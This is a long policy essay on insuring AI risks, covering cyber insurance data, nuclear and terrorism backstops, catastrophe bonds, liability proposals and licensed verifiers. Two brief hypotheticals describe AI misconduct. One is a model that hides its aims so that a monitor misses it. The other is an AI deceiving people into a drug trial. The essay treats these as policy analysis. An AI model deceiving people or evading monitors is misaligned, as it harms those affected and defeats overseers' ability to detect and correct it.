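In 2021 the listed insurers' ratios ranged from 9.2% at Arch to 130.6% at AIG, even though AIG had sold cyber insurance since the 1990s. Arch's low ratio probably makes its results look better than they were, because Arch has no entries for earlier years and many of its policies may have been too new to produce claims. Its ratio rose to 52.3% in 2022.

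Hartford's ratio stayed low throughout, but most insurers changed rank from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next, where 1 would mean an identical order, was about 0.5 from 2020 to 2021 but only about 0.1 from 2021 to 2022. Much of the difference between insurers in any one year therefore probably came from luck or changes in prices or customers, rather than lasting skill.

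A low loss ratio does not show that an insurer made anyone safer either. Hartford may have had safer customers from the start, or charged them more. Higher prices could also explain the recovery in 2022, when the median ratio fell to about 50%. If claims stayed the same, a 50% price increase would lower a ratio of 75% to 50%, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that many customers' premiums had doubled or tripled. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the ransomware gangs.

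### Do insured firms become more secure?

In a 2024 survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, 76% of companies said they had increased their security spending in order to apply for cyber insurance. This is evidence that applying changes behaviour, but the companies were describing their own motives, and some would have spent more anyway as attacks increased. Higher spending also does not guarantee fewer losses. In another survey, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included free help with managing risk.

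The most striking result comes from a specialist firm that scanned its customers' systems and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were using. Its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020, while other insurers faced a surge. The timing makes the result hard to dismiss, but there was no comparison group of similar customers who got no warning, and the firm may also have become stricter about whom it accepted. The percentage also doesn't show how many claims there were, so the fall could have been from 2,000 to 700 or from 20 to 7.

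Another such firm found that organisations using Google Workspace, Google's email and office software, had the fewest incidents. Google's security may be the reason, but small, new companies with simple systems may also be more likely to choose Workspace.

A simple comparison of insured and uninsured firms could mislead in either direction. In the German information economy, about two-thirds of businesses with at least 100 employees have cyber insurance, compared with 46% of small ones, according to ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*. Large firms are also more exposed to attacks. Suppose that 10% of large firms and 2% of small ones suffer an attack each year, and that insurance doesn't change those rates. In a sample with equal numbers of each, insurance would still appear to make firms less secure, because about 6.7% of the insured firms would suffer an attack, compared with 5.1%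 of the uninsured.

Insurers' choices about whom to cover have the opposite effect. If half of all applicants are careful and face a 4% risk, and the other half are careless and face a 10% risk, an insurer that rejects four-fifths of the careless ones has customers with an average risk of 5%. That is half the risk of the firms it rejected, even though no firm has become safer.

A fairer test would follow the same firms before and after they bought insurance, or assign help at random. For example, an insurer whose scan finds 2,000 customers with the same security weakness could email all of them, then telephone a random half. If about 50 of the 1,000 customers who were only emailed later filed claims for attacks, compared with about 25 of the 1,000 who were also called, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Insurers of AI agents could build such trials into their monitoring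 from the start.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most direct warning from cyber insurance is that low losses may not last. Cyber insurers had two decades of mostly low losses before ransomware, and specialist AI insurers have seen few claims so far. Low claims attract competitors, who then have a reason to drop expensive checks. An insurer that tests agents thoroughly may lose customers to one that does not, until a new kind of failure occurs.

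The precautions that cyber insurers eventually adopted are of little use against an agent's own mistakes. In the review of AI incidents that Hinton describes, Kenneally found no incident that standard security controls would have fully prevented. Multi-factor authentication confirms who is logging in, but it doesn't establish whether the refund agent was right to pay a customer. A spending cap or an employee's approval addresses that problem. Insurers can at least borrow the older principle of giving each user no more access than the job requires, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes as a minimum for agents' tools and data.

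Accidents may be easier to insure than attacks. Criminals adapt to a shop's defences, so their success rate should vary more than the error rate of an agent that misreads honest complaints, at least until the next model update. Unlike a ransom, compensation for the agent's mistakes also doesn't finance more of them. This advantage disappears when fraudsters learn to trick the agent.

Agents are also easier to test than a company's network, because an insurer can run many copies of them. But the insurer will learn less from remote scans. A scan can find an unprotected server, but it can't show whether the shop has removed its agent's spending cap, so the insurer needs the shop or its suppliers to give it access.

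Companies keep security breaches confidential partly because they fear lawsuits, and they have just as much reason to fear lawsuits over their agents' errors, even if data on those errors may be less useful to hackers than data on breaches. A report that the refund agent wrongly pays one customer in 1,000 could help the small traders prove that the shop was careless, so the shop's lawyer will probably advise against sharing it.

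Some security companies offer warranties as an alternative to cyber insurance. Since 2014, they have promised to compensate customers if their products fail. A vendor that guaranteed the refund agent could correct the agent itself, which an insurer cannot do. Woods and Wolff found that warranties often impose stricter conditions than insurance but have large gaps in coverage. One backup company advertised $5 million of protection but offered that amount only to customers storing five petabytes of data, about 5,000 times what a typical laptop holds. Another warranty paid at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need 1,000 infected machines to collect the full $1 million.

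Cyber insurers are furthest from solving the problem of shared suppliers. Some companies sell parametric coverage, which pays a fixed sum when a named cloud provider goes offline, whatever the customer's loss. The same kind of contract could cover an outage at a model provider, since anyone can observe an outage, but not a faulty update that makes agents approve too many refunds. Parametric coverage also gives the provider no reason to prevent the outage. To limit their losses from larger disasters, cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, exclude attacks by foreign states and limit how much coverage they sell. They have also asked the US government to share the largest losses, but there is no agreement yet on which losses it would cover or what insurers would do in return.

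## Who covers a loss too large for private insurers?

The agreement that cyber insurers want with the US government has precedents in nuclear power and terrorism. In both cases, private insurers were unwilling to cover the worst losses alone.

### What makes a loss uninsurable

An insurer with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $50 billion after a single AI disaster has an expected loss of $50 million a year. But if it holds $50 billion in capital to cover that claim, an 8% return on the capital costs $4 billion a year. An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back hurricane and earthquake policies, since those disasters rarely happen together. Sharing capital in this way would work less well for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophic AI failure could cause a market crash, and insurers' investments would then lose value just as the claims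 arrived.

Such totals are more likely when losses share a cause, because selling more policies then does not spread the risk. Insurers may also not know the probability. An insurer that charges for a chance of one in 1,000 when the true chance is one in 20 collects $50 million a year towards losses that average $2.5 billion a year. Insurers can cope with some uncertainty if they know what to look for. Trout found that life insurers, which plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property insurers lost heavily on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns.

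Insurance is useless if nobody can collect on it. That may happen if the harm exceeds everything the defendant and its insurer own, or if it leaves no working courts.

Leung and colleagues apply six tests of insurability to the risk that a major model provider fails. The risk passes two tests because the failure would be accidental and the insured businesses could not cause it. Insurers can partly estimate its probability from providers' records of past faults. The risk fails three tests because the losses would not be independent, the premium would not be affordable, and the losses have no clear upper limit.

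*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for AIUC, predicts that private insurers will manage catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. It calls any loss above $50 billion a "societal-scale" risk that private markets can hardly insure. The paper describes this threshold as a rule of thumb and does not derive it from insurers' capital. Its examples of large losses are the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure, which it says cost the United States tens of billions of dollars; the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars; and COVID-19, at about $20 trillion.

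These examples do not show how large a loss private insurers can cover. Trout cites early estimates that insurers paid only $400 million to $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike failure, which is too little to show whether they could pay tens of billions. They paid roughly $60 billion in 2026 dollars for the 2001 attacks, about 40% of the total cost, and the industry survived. Afterwards, however, they refused to keep selling the same coverage. The limit therefore depends on insurers' willingness to risk another such loss as well as their ability to pay.

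### Nuclear insurance in layers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, though it says the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. American electricity companies at first largely refused to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and capped their total liability for an accident. The amounts in the table come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

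| Source of money | When it is collected | Maximum |
|---|---|---:|
| Private insurers | Premiums every year | $500 million per site |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Only after an accident that exceeds the private coverage | $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| A surcharge on the same owners | Only if a court finds that the money above may run out | $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |

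The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the private coverage and the owners' main payments provide $15.5 billion. The surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that amount, the Act commits Congress only to deciding whether victims need more help, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as a third layer of coverage. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, sets public contributions in advance. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from other states.

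The largest American test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By 2003 the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the other reactor owners paid nothing.

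Insurers provide the private coverage through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect each site and give it a rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's findings, which suggests that they reflect real differences in safety. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year. Even if a good rating cut that by 40%, the saving of $440,000 would matter little to a plant with hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue. The pool probably gets more of its influence from the legal requirement to carry insurance, since an operator cannot ignore the inspectors and go uninsured.

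### The mutual and the peer inspectors

The accident also showed operators how much they could lose on their own property. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, accredit training and share incident records. An industry mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute and gives premium discounts for good performance. Regulators now require at least $1.06 billion of coverage for stabilising and cleaning up each reactor site, and only the mutual sells it.

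The Institute usually keeps its findings confidential, but it can put pressure on managers who ignore them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case in which the Institute sent its ignored warnings to a company's board and the regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Serious incidents fell sharply after the Institute began its work, and nuclear insurers have since passed less of their risk to reinsurers. The peer inspections very likely helped, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, and no comparison separates these causes. Operators also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because a meltdown destroys the owner's plant and turns the public against every other plant. AI developers may have less reason to cooperate, because a developer whose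 model helped an attacker damage a power grid would still have its data centres.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Insurers seem to have judged the early risk of nuclear accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. With about 70 reactors running, the insurers' figure meant an accident roughly every six years, and the government's meant one every 290 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

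The insurers' figure of one accident in 400 reactor-years fits the later record much less well. At that rate, about ten accidents would have been expected in the more than 4,000 reactor-years that American reactors have run since Three Mile Island, but there has not been another meltdown. Reactors probably became safer, but the insurers may also have expected fewer accidents than their premiums implied, because premiums include capital costs and often an extra charge for uncertainty.

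The useful precedent for AI is that nuclear insurers priced a rare danger cautiously before they had much data. But engineers had already studied how a reactor could fail, and nobody has a comparable account of how an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe.

### What a liability cap costs

When liability is capped, the public bears any harm above the cap. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 million a year, of which about $8.4 million lies above the $16.3 billion that insurers and reactor owners would pay. The owners pay nothing for that part of the risk, so they receive an implicit subsidy. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but would save insurers and owners only about $800,000 of that.

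Removing the cap would correct only part of this. An owner with $20 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so the safeguard would save it at most $1 million a year. Under the Act, the same owner pays only $166 million into the shared fund, about 1% of the total. Its own liability is therefore small, but the owners of the other 94 reactors have a reason to insist on the safeguard. The arrangement therefore depends on whether those owners can inspect its plant.

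*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a similar arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI models. Each developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophe it causes, up to a cap well above what it could otherwise pay, and would have to carry insurance for that amount. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. He gives no calculation for the $200 billion figure.

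Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. He argues that a cap does little damage in nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they keep looking for better safeguards. His objection is strongest against a low cap. If the cap is already more than developers and insurers could ever pay, abolishing it changes little, and some other measure has to provide the incentive.

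### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, much as many insurers now cover AI agents without pricing the risk. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion at the time, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage. Insurers also withdrew coverage, which stalled construction projects and left airlines unable to meet their lenders' requirements.

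Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop, now called the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Insurers must offer terrorism coverage to their commercial customers, and the government shares the largest losses. It pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million, the threshold since 2020. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, up to a programme-wide limit of $100 billion.

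An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums would have a deductible of $200 million. If an attack cost it $1.2 billion, it would pay the deductible and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government would pay $800 million. The insurer can plan for $400 million, so it can afford to sell the coverage.

The government backstop brought insurers back into the market, but it gives them less incentive to limit risk than they would have if they paid every claim. The government charges them no premium in advance, though it can later recover some of its payments through a surcharge on policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. The programme restored coverage, but it paid no claims in its first two decades, so its ability to compensate victims quickly is less clear.

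Even if a government promises nothing, it would probably pay to rescue an important industry or help victims after a disaster. If it commits beforehand, it can demand premiums, safety tests and access to information in return. It would also have to decide what counts as an "AI incident", and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over that definition. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, insurers, developers and the government could disagree over whether this was an AI failure, a cyberattack or terrorism.

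### Four proposals for AI catastrophes

The proposals for the most advanced AI developers differ on who would provide the money and who would have a reason to monitor the developer.

| Proposal | Who pays after a catastrophe | Who monitors | The developer's remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by developers | All members, then any reinsurers | Other members and the mutual's inspectors | Lower contributions and continued membership |
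| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Investors and their advisers, mainly before they buy | A lower interest rate on the next bond |
| Government insurer | The government, partly from fees | Experts who estimate the risk | A lower fee, if it reflects the developer's own safeguards |
| Higher damages for near misses | The developer, as far as its assets and insurance allow | Courts after a smaller accident, and liability insurers before one | Avoiding smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger |

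One option is a **mutual**, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Shipowners formed their first mutual, known as a club, in 1855, when ordinary insurers would not cover their new liabilities. Afroze reports that these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion, and have agreed to contribute up to about $9 billion if that runs out. Afroze proposes separate AI pools for finance, hiring and health care. Each would cover losses of up to $50 million itself, share those between $50 million and $500 million with the other pools, and buy reinsurance above that.

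These amounts suit large lawsuits better than a catastrophe costing more than $50 billion. A mutual of five leading developers would need $10 billion from each to cover even that much, whereas the nuclear scheme spreads its payments across 95 reactors. The developers would also be closer rivals than the electricity companies, many of which had local monopolies when they began inspecting one another. An inspector from a competing laboratory might learn trade secrets. Outside inspectors could reduce this problem, but the developers would still own the mutual and might agree to demand too little of one another. Trout suggests that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, so an owners' vote could set contributions too low.

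Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they monitor one another. This would keep a careless developer from leaving victims with the whole cost, but other companies might have to pay for damage caused by a rival they had no power to stop. Collective liability works better if members can inspect and expel one another, as they could in a mutual insurer.

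Suppose a developer arranges a three-year, $1 billion catastrophe bond. Investors place the $1 billion in a trust and receive the interest it earns, plus $60 million a year from the developer. If a defined disaster happens during the three years, the trust pays the $1 billion towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the money is already in the trust, payment does not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

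Daniel Reti and Weil argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that such bonds could also press developers to adopt stricter safety standards. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers author profile, so he may benefit if investors need such measurements. In *AI Risk Bonds* (2026), Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini propose a version for unpredictable behaviour by present-day systems, in which bonds on riskier systems pay investors a higher return. A developer with a safer system might, for example, pay $40 million a year instead of $60 million.

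That saving depends on investors recognising the safer developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* questions whether they can do so without the same costly tests an insurer would need, and notes that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber coverage. A bond also needs a trigger that everyone can observe. A week-long outage is easy to observe, but it is a poor trigger for losses from a model that helps someone make a weapon. Leung and colleagues say nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond because there is no accepted trigger. Once a developer has sold a bond at a fixed rate, becoming safer does not lower what it pays investors until it sells another.

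In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge a fee for each large training run. If a run created a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, the fee would be $1 billion. The government would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including developers.

The survey would reward honest answers through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but the group predicted that only 25% would, those 40% get the bonus. People usually expect their own view to be more common than those who disagree with them expect, so their honest answer is most likely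 to be more common than predicted. Developers would still want a low fee, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

The method can reward honesty, but it cannot supply knowledge that no expert has. Trout criticises the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators because they depended only on a plant's power output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more safely. The AI fee he recommends might have a similar flaw, because it would be tied to the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards, a developer could lower its fee mainly by training a smaller model.

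He would spend some of the fees on safety research, which benefits every developer but which each would rather let the others fund. The government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the formula he recommends, if four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

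**Higher damages for near misses.** Under Weil's proposal, courts would award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, so no new fund is needed. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the 100 victims, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

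That amount is enough only if the smaller accident is certain to reach court. If the chance were 10%, the total award would have to be ten times as large, or $20 billion. Trout objects that courts' estimates would be erratic and that developers might invest in lawyers instead of safety. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This fairly answers the charge of guesswork, but it does not help a developer predict the size of the award.

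The proposals can be combined. A mutual could pay first, bonds could add some capital, and a government insurer could cover losses beyond what those two can cover. Higher damages could give developers a reason to prevent the largest losses even if nobody has insured them.

### Harm that leaves nobody to pay

Some researchers warn that a loss of control over advanced AI could end in human extinction. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that nobody could bring a lawsuit afterwards. No insurer, investor or government could pay compensation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure extinction, but suggests that insuring smaller, related risks may help control the risk of extinction.

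Making an insurer pay for smaller accidents reduces the risk of extinction only if the same precautions reduce both. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. A monitor that catches clumsy deception would prevent 90% of smaller accidents but would not stop a model that hides its aims well. Research into the model's aims would prevent only 50% of smaller accidents but would also halve the chance of extinction. An insurer that pays for the smaller accidents will prefer the monitor. Weil recognises this problem and would therefore base punitive damages on how much the best precaution against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

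He also concedes that his method fails if developers expect few smaller accidents before a catastrophe, since they would then expect few awards. Developers could still pay for the danger in advance through Trout's fee. For extinction, though, the fee would be a tax on risky development, because the insurance could never pay out.

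## Can insurers be relied on to act as regulators?

A public regulator is supposed to consider all the harm an activity causes, while an insurer considers the harm it may have to pay for. Legal scholars disagree about how much this difference matters. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can often regulate safety better than the state. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply that insurers mostly limit the moral hazard that insurance itself creates.

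### What each side assumes

Ben-Shahar and Logue condensed their case in an article for the Cato Institute, which begins with insurers' advantage in information. A shop knows which precautions it has taken, but an insurer with thousands of customers is better placed to know how much each one is worth. A government agency may inspect only a small sample of companies, and a court learns only what the two sides present.

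Insurers also pay for their own mistakes, whereas an agency that writes a bad rule bears none of the resulting harm. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps what it would have paid out for every covered loss it prevents. Competition should also reward good rules. If a precaution costs less than the claims it prevents, an insurer can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from rivals.

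Prices also let customers with different costs make different choices. Suppose having an employee approve large refunds would prevent $9,000 of losses a year at each of two shops, but would cost one shop $4,000 a year and the other $15,000. If an insurer offers $9,000 off the annual premium for this precaution, only the first shop will adopt it. A law requiring the precaution everywhere would cost the second shop $6,000 a year more than the precaution saved.

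Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz call the idea of insurers as regulators the "regulation thesis". They accept that insurers use deductibles, inspections and conditions to fight moral hazard, but they think these measures offset only part of the carelessness that insurance causes. If a shop drops a $30,000 testing programme because it has insurance, and its insurer makes it restore $20,000 of that, the shop is still less careful than it was without insurance. They doubt that insurers often do better than this. Trout adds that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to gain market share, and encouraging customers to comply superficially or hide information.

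Data alone does not ensure that insurers will reduce risk. Property insurers have far more experience of storms and fires than anyone has of AI agents, yet *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz 2026) describes their record in promoting adaptation to climate change as mixed. Insurers can also cover a risk without reducing it. CSIS reports that Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, partly because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

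The premise about information is the weakest for AI agents. Insurers have few claims to learn from, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* concludes that without independent evaluations of models, underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. A government could order every model provider to report its failures, but an insurer can question only its own customers and any suppliers that choose to cooperate. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) suggests that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price. Insurers may therefore need the state to require disclosure before they can regulate safety.

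Insurers bear losses only up to the policy limit. An insurer that pays at most $1 million gains nothing by reducing a $3 million accident to $2 million. Competition rewards insurers for good rules only if customers can recognise them, and many buyers of cyber insurance chose the insurer with the shortest questionnaire.

It also matters whose insurer pays. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that health insurers do not ask which products their customers buy, so they cannot reward people for choosing safe ones. A manufacturer's liability insurer does examine the product's design and the factory's quality controls. A small trader's own insurer would be in the same position as the health insurers, because it would know nothing about the shop's refund agent. Their argument therefore supports liability insurance for deployers and developers much more than insurance for potential victims.

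### Why an insurer may leave a risk alone

Suppose insurers together expect to pay $100 million in claims for refund agents next year. A $3 million research project would cut those claims by 10%, but the results would be out of date a year later. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $1 million of the $10 million total, and its competitors, who could use the results too, would save the rest. That insurer would lose $2 million if it paid for the project alone. Insurers can share such costs, as American car insurers do for crash tests, but each would prefer the others to pay.

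Customers may also leave before a safety investment pays off. Suppose an insurer can spend $50,000 on improving a shop's payment controls, which would lower its expected claims by $20,000 a year for five years. If the shop stays, the insurer saves $100,000. If half of all customers change insurer every year, the expected saving is

$20,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = $38,750,

which is less than the cost. A five-year contract would solve this, but few insurers would promise to cover an agent for five years when its model may change next month.

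Insurers can raise the price or exclude the risk without investing in testing. An insurer with 200 agent policies and a profit of $5,000 on each makes $1 million a year, so it cannot afford a $1.5 million team to test the agents. It can instead charge everyone a cautious flat price, or exclude agents and keep selling the rest of the policy. Neither option prevents agents from making mistakes, such as issuing refunds in error. A specialist with 2,000 customers could afford the team, which is one of the better arguments for specialist insurers.

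Insurers as a group may even earn less if safety improves. If premiums are 25% higher than expected claims, $100 million in claims leaves insurers $25 million for expenses and profit. A safeguard that halves claims everywhere will eventually halve that $25 million too, as competition brings premiums down. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that each insurer gains in the short term by reducing its own customers' risk, but that all insurers have a long-term interest in keeping risk in the world.

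That interest is probably weak in a market this young. Most deployers have no AI-specific policy, and if halving the price doubled the number of customers, insurers would collect the same total in premiums. Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that affordable coverage enlarges the market. The danger would grow if the law made coverage compulsory, since a lower price would then attract few new customers.

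An insurer's decisions can shape conduct whatever its motives. In a 2025 paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Miranda Bogen and Tina Park describe private insurance as an alternative way to govern AI. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) summarises their paper as saying that three professions decide what is insurable. Actuaries estimate how likely and how costly failures are, often from assumptions and substitute data. Lawyers negotiate which losses a policy covers. Underwriters decide whom to accept, what to charge and which precautions to require, often case by case because data is scarce.

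Companies must take precautions to get and keep coverage, and Bogen and Park expect these to influence the whole field. The precautions could include internal oversight, technical tests and built-in safeguards. Dawson and Wahl, who write for the AI insurer Armilla, conclude that the market is already creating a system of accountability. But they also observe that the largest AI developers may be able to insure themselves. Underwriters would then set rules for businesses that use a model while having little influence on the company that trained it.

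### Trout's test

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to identify when insurance makes companies safer than liability law alone would. Insurance has what he calls a "net regulatory effect" if it brings a company's precautions closer to the efficient level despite moral hazard. For this to happen, something must already be making the company too careless, and the insurer must be able and willing to correct it.

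Suppose the efficient amount for a company to spend on precautions is $100,000 a year. The figures in the table are invented.

| Company and insurer | Spending without insurance | Effect of moral hazard | Effect of the insurer's demands | Spending with insurance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful company, demanding insurer | $100,000 | −$40,000 | +$40,000 | $100,000 |
| Careless company, demanding insurer | $50,000 | −$20,000 | +$60,000 | $90,000 |
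| Careless company, lax insurer | $50,000 | −$20,000 | +$10,000 | $40,000 |

Abraham and Schwarcz's description fits a careful company, because even an excellent insurer can only undo the harm that insurance itself did to the company's safety. Insurance improves safety only when a careless company has a demanding insurer.

A company may be careless because it could not pay for the harm it causes, expects a government rescue, is close to bankruptcy, or has overconfident managers. Competition can also make it neglect safety. Trout finds several of these problems among leading AI developers, which are competing for market share and have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can copy.

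Whether an insurer corrects the problem depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. Risks are harder to manage when they change quickly or when lawyers can reduce claims more cheaply than engineers can. This is why Trout wants clear liability rules and a mutual insurer for the leading developers.

For an ordinary refund agent, these conditions tend not to hold for the same errors. Small mistakes are frequent enough for an insurer to learn from, but the shop already has good reason to prevent them. The shop has less reason to prevent a $3 million error that it could not pay for, but an insurer will see few errors of that size.

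Trout answers that insurers need not wait for claims. An insurer that knowingly covers a rare disaster has a strong reason to work out how it could happen and to monitor its customers, because pooling does little to reduce that kind of risk. This is plausible for an insurer with a few large customers, but less so for one that covers thousands of shops, each of which pays too little to justify studying its agent in detail.

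### Licensed regulators and verifiers

Insurance is one way to use private companies as regulators, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) discusses it alongside other market mechanisms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Regulated companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

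A government might allow refund agents no more than one wrong payment in 10,000. One private regulator might require employees to approve large refunds, while another might check every payment with software. The government would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to stay within it. The government would still have to measure the results, which is as hard for it as for an insurer when failures are rare.

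Several recent American proposals use a related idea, the independent verification organisation. This is a licensed body that checks AI systems against measurable standards of risk. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and funded the CSIS analysis, which recommends it.

| Proposal | Who would license verifiers | What verification would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 | The state's consumer protection department | Count as evidence in civil lawsuits | Law since June 2026, with a pilot of up to five verifiers from July 2027 |
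| Ohio's House Bill 628 | The attorney general | Create a presumption that the company is not liable | In committee in early August 2026 |
| California's Senate Bill 813 | The state | Protect the company from some liability | Before the legislature in August 2026 |
| The federal Great American AI Act | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Show that a large developer complies with the law | Discussion draft from June 2026, not enacted by December |

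Participation is voluntary in Connecticut. Under the federal draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Illinois and New York already require outside audits of leading developers, but they neither license the auditors nor give the results any legal effect.

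A verifier and an insurer could run the same tests but have different incentives. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $50,000 to check an agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million loss. The verifier keeps its fee if it approves the agent, although it may lose business or its licence after a scandal. An insurer that covers the loss in full expects to pay $500,000 on average, so it would refuse cover, demand changes or charge at least that much. However, the insurer has no reason to look for harm outside the policy, whereas the state can tell a verifier to check for discrimination or breaches of privacy.

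AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, who would have a reason to be lenient. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead. CSIS, which attributes this objection to Weil, accepts that credit rating agencies failed in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. It replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the state bills bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they check.

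These rules help, but the verifier would still depend on its clients for fees. Official status is not a sufficient safeguard either, because the American securities regulator had formally recognised the largest rating agencies since 1975. A state could further reduce the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers, or by letting insurers choose the verifiers.

Insurers with their own money at risk also misjudged the products behind that crisis. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* quotes an OECD report that found insurers' guarantees had raised the credit standing of complex financial products and made them more attractive to investors. An insurer that badly underestimates a risk can therefore spread it further than a lenient verifier would.

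CSIS expects verification to supplement insurers' scrutiny, but Ohio's bill could weaken that scrutiny. To overcome the presumption against liability, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled its verifier or concealed a serious risk it discovered later. A company that was merely careless would rarely have to pay, so its insurer would have little reason to look for carelessness the verifier missed. Connecticut's approach, which treats verification as evidence, leaves insurers with more reason to look.

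### Harms and people outside the policy

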